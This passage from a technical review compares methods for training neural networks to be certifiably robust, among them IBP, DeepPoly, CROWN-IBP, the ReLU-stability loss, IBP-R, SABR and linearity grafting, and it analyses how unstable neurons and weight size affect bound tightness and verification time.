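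| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, the order reversed and DeepPoly beat IBP in every row. Smoothed DeepPoly was also the best of the four at the two small radii. At the two large radii, ordinary IBP training stayed ahead, by more than three points on CIFAR-10. The smoothed runs used short schedules and little tuning, which may explain part of that gap. Balauca and colleagues say that other causes of the paradox may remain.

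A version that needs less computation, which averages gradients over two perturbed copies, scaled to a five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, it certified 59.34% of CIFAR-10 images, versus 56.36% for MTL-IBP on the same network. CNN7, which has 17 million parameters, still does better with MTL-IBP, but training it on DeepPoly bounds required too much computation to try.

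The best weighting for CROWN-IBP also depends on the radius. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the weight that CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds keep at the end of training. High values worked best at 2/255, while values near zero were essential at 8/255. After tuning, CROWN-IBP certified 60.94% of images at 2/255 with 76.33% ordinary accuracy, and IBP certified 55.99% with 69.18%. The rule that looser bounds train better therefore applies mainly at large radii. Balauca and colleagues suggest that this may be because large regions require stronger regularisation, which loose bounds supply.

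### How much small accuracy gaps mean

Many of the differences above are one or two percentage points, and tuning alone can produce gaps of that size. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method the same budget of 300 training configurations on CNN7 and looked for the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy, instead of a single best setting. At 8/255, their tuned settings with the highest listed certified accuracy were these:

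| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.18% | 35.27% |

All four certified accuracies lie within one point of each other, and each has a standard error of about half a point from the random choice of the 10,000 test images alone. Tuning had a larger effect, raising CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy by 1.8 points at 8/255 and 3.8 points at 2/255 over the already retuned figures of Mao and colleagues.

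Researchers in this field also commonly tune on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues, who cite Shi and colleagues' work as an example, tuned on held-out training images instead and got worse results at 2/255 for every method. Published accuracies are therefore probably too high, although this needn't change the ranking of methods.

Implementation errors, particularly in batch normalisation, add to the uncertainty. Mao and colleagues found code that computed the mean and standard deviation from only part of each batch, and code that changed them between the attack and the ordinary loss within one training step. Both errors change the network on which the loss is computed.

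By these standards, the combined gain from batch normalisation, initialisation and penalties, 3.85 points over five runs, is too large to be due to chance. The 1.17-point gain from the balancing penalty exceeds the variation between runs, but is small enough that different tuning might remove it. ParamRamp's 0.29-point gain over ReLU with CROWN-IBP training at 2/255 is too small to support any conclusion.

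Kaulen and colleagues got better trade-offs from IBP training when they kept more weight on the ordinary loss for longer than earlier work had. That loss favors neurons that are active on unperturbed images, so the change may have kept more of them from going inactive, but they measured accuracy and not neuron states.

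## Training methods that target unstable neurons

Training on interval bounds changes weights, interval widths and neuron states simultaneously. Adding a term to the training loss that acts on unstable neurons tests more directly whether they make bounds loose. Most work on this starts from PGD training and certifies the trained networks with a strong verifier, so it mainly reports verification times and certified accuracies, which are only indirect evidence about IBP.

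### The ReLU-stability loss

The product l·u is negative exactly when a neuron is unstable. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty for every neuron to the PGD training loss:

penalty = −tanh(1 + l·u).

Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends. The penalty is close to 1 for a neuron whose interval extends far to both sides of zero, −0.76 when one bound is exactly zero, and close to −1 for a clearly stable neuron.

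Because tanh levels off, the penalty has little effect on very wide intervals. Its gradient with respect to l·u is largest at l·u = −1, for example at [−1, 1], and is more than a trillion times smaller at [−4, 4]. Training can also reduce the penalty by making weights smaller while the neuron stays unstable. Shrinking [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1] lowers the penalty from 0 to −0.757, almost as much as moving one end to zero would.

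Xiao and colleagues compute the bounds l and u either with plain IBP or with a tighter version that merges weights through stably active neurons. For example, let x range over [0, 1] and let two neurons compute x + 2 and 2 − x. Both are always active and their sum is always 4, but IBP bounds the sum by [3, 5]. The tighter version treats the two ReLUs as the identity, so x cancels and the bound is exactly 4. This removes the error that IBP makes on active neurons.

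The two versions agree closely in the first two layers of a small digit-classification network, but not in the third, which has 100 neurons. The table gives the average number of third-layer neurons that each method labels unstable at ε = 0.1. The verifier's count comes from linear programming, so it may still be slightly too high.

| Network | Verifier | Tighter intervals | Plain IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
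| Without the ReLU-stability loss | 31.7 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
| With the ReLU-stability loss | 14.7 | 19.0 | 33.5 |

The loss more than halved all three counts, but IBP still labelled more than twice as many neurons unstable as the verifier did. By this rough measure, IBP was about equally imprecise on both networks. The measure covers only one layer in each of the two networks, and it does not directly show how much wider than necessary IBP's bounds are.

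### How much the loss added

Xiao and colleagues built up their training method in steps. They began with ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. They then deleted weights below 0.001 and replaced neurons that rarely change state. Neurons active on fewer than 10% of training images were replaced with zero, and those inactive on fewer than 10% were replaced with the identity. Finally, they added the ReLU-stability loss. The table shows results on digits at ε = 0.1 for a network with about 4,800 ReLUs.

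| Training, each row adding to the one above | Unstable neurons | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,517.9 | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 505.3 | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| Deletion of small weights | 502.7 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Replacement of rarely switching neurons | 278.2 | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| ReLU-stability loss | 101.0 | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

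The first row covers 100 images with a time limit of one hour per image, while the other rows cover 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes per image.

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, about 70% of the total fall in unstable neurons came from ℓ1 regularisation, which contains no term for stability. Deleting small weights hardly changed the number of unstable neurons but nearly halved the solving time. Adding the ReLU-stability loss then cut the number by 64% and the time by a factor of 13. This last step is the best evidence that stability itself speeds up verification, because the networks with and without this loss had the same ℓ1 penalty. But the loss can also shrink weights, and they don't report weight sizes.

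The loss raised certified accuracy because the verifier ran out of time on far fewer images, not because of greater robustness. At most 94.45% of images could be robust without the loss and 94.38% with it, because the verifier found attacks or errors on the rest.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the loss cut the number of unstable neurons from 665.9 to 54.2 and raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and the upper bound on the share of robust images fell from 33.46% to 22.74%, so the network became less robust but much easier to verify. At 2/255, the number of unstable neurons fell from 360.0 to 234.3, while certified accuracy rose only from 45.53% to 45.93%. Computing the penalty with plain IBP left only 170.1 unstable neurons but lowered certified accuracy to 44.44%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable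 neurons.

*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee et al., 2021) calls this method "less effective than other certified defenses" in its discussion of earlier work. Published figures support this, since IBP training with Shi and colleagues' improvements certifies about 34% at 8/255, though with a much larger network. These figures compare whole training methods, so they don't show what the ReLU-stability loss would add to IBP training. Lee and colleagues' own method changes how the bounds treat unstable neurons, without trying to reduce their number. It uses CROWN-style bounds but chooses flat lower lines for more neurons, because they find that this makes the training loss smoother.

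### IBP-R

De Palma and colleagues replace the tanh with the area of the triangle relaxation. For each neuron, IBP-R adds

penalty = (ρ/2) · max(0, −l) · max(0, u),

where ρ is a weight and l and u come from IBP. The penalty is zero for stable neurons, and its pull grows with the width of an unstable interval instead of vanishing. It also pushes a neuron towards whichever state is nearer. For the interval [−0.1, 1.9], raising l reduces the triangle's area 19 times as fast as lowering u by the same amount, so the neuron tends to become active. The IBP loss, by contrast, can only push u down.

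IBP-R also runs its PGD attacks over a region larger than the one to be certified. The attack radius is 2.1 times the certified radius at 2/255 and 1.7 times at 8/255. The penalty uses IBP bounds for the same enlarged region, and an ℓ1 term keeps the weights small.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R reached 78.19% ordinary and 61.97% certified accuracy. COLT reached almost the same figures but took more than three times as long to train. At 8/255, certified accuracy was 27.87% for IBP-R and 28.73% for COLT, both below what IBP training reached on larger networks. De Palma and colleagues also tried switching the penalty off for images on which the attack succeeded, since robustness cannot be proved for those images. At 8/255 this raised ordinary accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered certified accuracy by 0.3.

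The IBP-R paper doesn't report the share of unstable neurons or results without the larger attacks, the triangle penalty or the ℓ1 term, so it is unclear which of the three produced the gain. Mao and colleagues found that the IBP box of an IBP-R network is still about 30 times too wide at 2/255, yet branch and bound can certify most of the images that the network classifies correctly. IBP-R therefore makes networks suitable for tight verifiers but doesn't make IBP itself precise.

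### The shrinking factor in SABR

In SABR, Müller and colleagues multiply the output radius of each unstable neuron by 0.8 during training. If the centre stays at u/2, this shrinks the output interval from [0, u] to [0.1u, 0.9u].

These bounds are no longer sound, meaning they may exclude values the neuron can take. A truly unstable neuron outputs 0 for some inputs and, if its upper bound u is exact, outputs u for others. SABR's small boxes already don't cover the full perturbation region, but without shrinking, their bounds are valid inside the small box. With shrinking, the loss may be lower than the worst-case loss even inside that box. Certificates are still valid because the verifier computes sound bounds after training.

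A path that passes through an unstable neuron in each of six ReLU layers keeps only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of its usual radius. Shrinking therefore reduces how much unstable neurons add to the loss, which weakens the pressure to stabilise them. It can even reward instability, because a neuron's output radius jumps from 0.4u to 0.5u when l rises to zero and the neuron becomes active. The ReLU-stability loss and the shrinking factor have opposite effects on instability, though both are meant to improve certified accuracy. This makes sense if unstable neurons help the network classify images and a strong verifier can handle a moderate number of them.

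### Replacing ReLUs with lines

Linearity grafting removes instability by replacing some ReLUs with a linear function γz + ω whose slope and constant are learned. A linear neuron needs no relaxation, whatever its interval. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and mainly replaced neurons that were often unstable and contributed little to the output.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, choose neurons that matter more to the bounds. They start with an adversarially trained network and work backwards from the last hidden layer. A neuron's score is the largest product of its interval width and the absolute value of an outgoing weight, taken over the sample images and the chosen neurons of the next layer. Among the neurons that are most often unstable, they replace those with the highest scores. They then replace additional neurons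 that are often unstable and continue adversarial training.

The table compares the two selection rules on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, before Han and Kim add any further penalties. They label neurons with α,β-CROWN, a verifier much tighter than IBP, so the shares aren't comparable with IBP counts.

| Network | Selection rule | Unstable | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig | no grafting | 17.75% | 86.76% | 1.50% |
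| ConvBig | Chen and colleagues | 5.99% | 77.73% | 35.30% |
| ConvBig | Han and Kim | 5.57% | 74.31% | 46.20% |
| ConvHuge (17 million parameters) | no grafting | 17.32% | 89.56% | 0.20% |
| ConvHuge | Chen and colleagues | 9.21% | 78.65% | 9.40% |
| ConvHuge | Han and Kim | 8.80% | 79.62% | 32.30% |

Grafting greatly reduces instability and raises certified accuracy, but in these comparisons, which neurons remain unstable matters more than how many. On ConvHuge, the two rules leave almost the same share of neurons unstable, yet their certified accuracies differ by a factor of more than three. At 8/255 on CNN-B, a smaller network, Han and Kim's rule leaves more neurons unstable than Chen and colleagues' (14.27% against 12.35%) but certifies 15.7% of images, compared with 4.7%.

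Han and Kim explain the gain through the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change within the region. They state that grafting an unstable neuron with a slope of at most 1 never increases this constant. The difference network is a counterexample. At b = 0 its output is always 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but replacing one of its two ReLUs with 0.4x gives 0.4x − ReLU(x), which has a positive Lipschitz constant. Their proof compares interval widths, which do not account for cancellation.

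Grafting can also widen IBP's intervals. With a slope of 0.4, the interval [−0.1, 1.9] gets an output width of 0.8 instead of the ReLU's 1.9, but [−1.9, 0.1] gets 0.8 instead of 0.1, because a line doesn't clip negative values. Grafting helps IBP mainly when most of the interval is positive.

On CNN-B, the constant fell from 65.95 after adversarial training to 16.63 with the full method. Grafting the neurons with the lowest scores instead of the highest gave a similar constant, 17.49, and certified accuracy was 51.7% instead of 52.0%, or three fewer images out of 1,000. Choosing neurons by score therefore explains little of the gain on this network.

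#### The slope loss

Han and Kim also introduce a penalty based on the slope s = u/(u − l) of the triangle relaxation's chord:

slope loss = 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²).

For grafted neurons, s is the slope γ of the line. Multiplying all of a neuron's bounds by the same factor leaves s unchanged, so smaller weights alone cannot reduce this loss, though they can reduce the ReLU-stability loss. Han and Kim describe the loss as pushing slopes away from ½, towards 0 (inactive neurons) or 1 (active neurons). The printed formula instead falls steadily from 1 at s = 1 to 0.04 at s = 0, so it pushes every unstable neuron towards inactivity. Replacing (1 − s)² with (1 − 2s)² would make the formula match the description. Han and Kim don't report the shares of active and inactive neurons, so it is unclear which formula the experiments used.

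They tested each selection rule with each loss on ConvBig, using ℓ1 regularisation and deleting 30% of the weights in all four cases.

| Selection rule | Loss | Unstable | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU-stability | 6.73% | 77.04% | 41.30% | 104 s |
| Chen and colleagues | slope | 4.60% | 75.37% | 45.40% | 76 s |
| Han and Kim | ReLU-stability | 5.83% | 71.55% | 49.70% | 38 s |
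| Han and Kim | slope | 2.94% | 69.14% | 50.60% | 27 s |

Han and Kim give 6.06% elsewhere for what appears to be the first network. Compared with that row, the new selection rule lowers the unstable share by 0.9 points and raises certified accuracy by 8.4 points. The slope loss lowers the unstable share by 2.1 points but raises certified accuracy by only 4.1 points. Both methods lower ordinary accuracy, and the selection rule lowers it more, so part of the gain in certified accuracy may come from a less sensitive network.

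On digits, the full method left 0.25% of ConvBig's neurons unstable, compared with 5.05% for Chen and colleagues' selection with the ReLU-stability loss. But its certified accuracy was lower (81.80% against 95.30%), and verification took more than twice as long. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark on CNN-B, MTL-IBP left more neurons unstable than IBP training (7.43% against 1.45%) but certified more images (57.0% against 49.5%).

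### Width and distance to stability

Stabilising a neuron and narrowing its interval are different aims. An interval can be narrow and contain zero, or wide and lie entirely on one side of it. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, gives each aim its own penalty, computed with IBP and averaged over all hidden neurons:

width penalty = mean of (u − l)  
distance penalty = mean of min(max(0, −l), max(0, u)).

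The second measures how far an unstable neuron is from the nearer stable state. Tsay also tests the ReLU-stability loss, ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation, and a penalty on the relaxation gap. That gap is the difference between a problem's true optimum and the bound obtained by letting the 0-or-1 variables in the exact formulation take fractional values.

Each network here is a small approximation of a computationally demanding calculation, rather than an image classifier, and a solver searches its whole input domain for the best input. In one problem, the network predicts the distribution of costs for opening any subset of 50 possible facilities, and the solver chooses which to open. The table shows results for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, including prediction error, where lower is better.

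| Penalty | Weight | Prediction error | Unstable, of 125 | Relaxation gap | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3.06 | 125.0 | 2,469,370 | 702 s |
| ℓ1 | 0.0001 | 2.87 | 103.7 | 7,634 | 0.61 s |
| width | 0.01 | 2.86 | 18.9 | 756 | 0.19 s |
| distance | 0.01 | 2.86 | 29.9 | 1,201 | 0.34 s |
| relaxation gap | 0.0001 | 3.07 | 125.0 | 22,936 | 104 s |
| width and relaxation gap | 0.001 | 2.91 | 48.4 | 398 | 0.39 s |

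The width and distance penalties gave the same prediction error, but the width penalty left fewer neurons unstable, even though only the distance penalty targets instability directly. One likely reason is that narrow intervals are less likely to contain zero. Another is that a layer's interval widths depend on the clipped widths of the previous layer, so the width penalty also rewards switching off earlier neurons. The penalties had equal weights but may not have been equally strong, so tuning the weights may change the ranking.

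The effects of stability and weight size are easier to tell apart in the ℓ1 row. The number of unstable neurons fell by only 17%, while the relaxation gap fell by a factor of over 300 and the solving time by a factor of over 1,000, so most of the speed-up cannot come from having fewer unstable neurons.

The relaxation-gap penalty, by contrast, tightens the relaxation without stabilising neurons. On the Himmelblau function, a standard two-input test problem, it cut the gap of a five-layer network from 350.81 to 0.01 while all 125 neurons stayed unstable. This is possible because the relaxation error depends on how neurons combine. For example, when a solver minimises a positively weighted sum of ReLUs in a network with one hidden layer, the lower sides of the triangle relaxations coincide with the ReLUs, so the bound is exact however many neurons are unstable. The Himmelblau network still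 took 582 seconds to solve, so the number of unstable neurons affects the search even when the starting bound is almost exact.

The ReLU-stability loss had almost no effect on the same function. At a weight of 0.001, it left 123.0 neurons unstable, compared with 53.7 for the distance penalty and 51.2 for the width penalty. Tsay suggests that the loss has a weaker gradient. Its tanh levels off when intervals are wide, as they often are when they cover the whole input domain, which would explain the weaker gradient. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, small perturbation radii and ℓ1 regularisation kept the intervals narrower.

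Tsay's results only partly transfer to certification. A neuron that is stable over the whole input domain is linear everywhere and adds no flexibility to the network. In an image classifier, a neuron can be stable around each image but active for some images and inactive for others, so it can still add flexibility.

### Fewer unstable neurons, smaller weights or more inactive neurons

Because interval widths depend on the scale of the weights, a penalty can fall without any change in what the network computes. Multiplying one hidden layer's weights and biases by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10 divides that layer's distances to stability by 10 and its triangle areas by 100, without changing the neuron states or the final bounds. Tsay's penalties greatly reduced the number of unstable neurons, which shows that they did more than rescale the weights. No such counts have been published for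 IBP-R, but measuring tightness before and after adding its penalty would show whether the penalty does more than rescale.

To control for weight size, one could train a network without a stability term and adjust its ℓ1 regularisation until its interval widths, relative to its neurons' values, matched those of a network trained with the term. Any remaining difference in verification time would be evidence that the neurons' states affect it. Xiao and colleagues came close to this control, but they kept the ℓ1 penalty fixed instead of matching the widths.

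Xiao and colleagues, Han and Kim, and Tsay do not report stably active and stably inactive neurons separately, so their results cannot show the effect of inactivity. The distinction matters because stabilising a neuron in either state removes DeepPoly's error at that neuron, but removes IBP's error only if the neuron becomes inactive. One could test for the effect by training two networks to the same share of unstable neurons and the same ordinary accuracy, one with mostly active and the other with mostly inactive stable neurons, and comparing their IBP tightness.

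### Stability at other radii

A neuron that is stable at the training ε may be unstable at a larger one. For example, a first-layer neuron with centre −0.5 whose absolute weights add up to 4 has the interval [−0.9, −0.1] at ε = 0.1, so it is inactive. At ε = 0.15 its interval is [−1.1, 0.1], so it is unstable. In later layers the interval radius can grow faster than ε, as Müller and colleagues' theorem describes for layers with mostly negative centres, so many neurons may become unstable within a small range of ε.

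The form of the penalty affects how far the bounds of stable neurons are from zero. The triangle and distance penalties are zero once a neuron is stable, so they don't push its bounds any further. The ReLU-stability loss keeps pushing, but its gradient with respect to l·u is only a sixth as large at l·u = 1 as at l·u = 0, where a neuron becomes stable. A neuron that is stable at one perturbation radius is also stable at smaller radii. IBP-R uses this by penalising instability at 4.2/255 for a network that it certifies at 2/255.

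Grafted neurons don't have this problem, because their activation is linear at every radius. Smaller weights also help at every radius, because they narrow all the intervals. Testing one network at several radii could therefore help separate the causes. If the gain came mostly from moving intervals just past zero, it should disappear quickly beyond the training radius, and if it came from smaller weights, it should shrink gradually. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius and verified it only at that radius.
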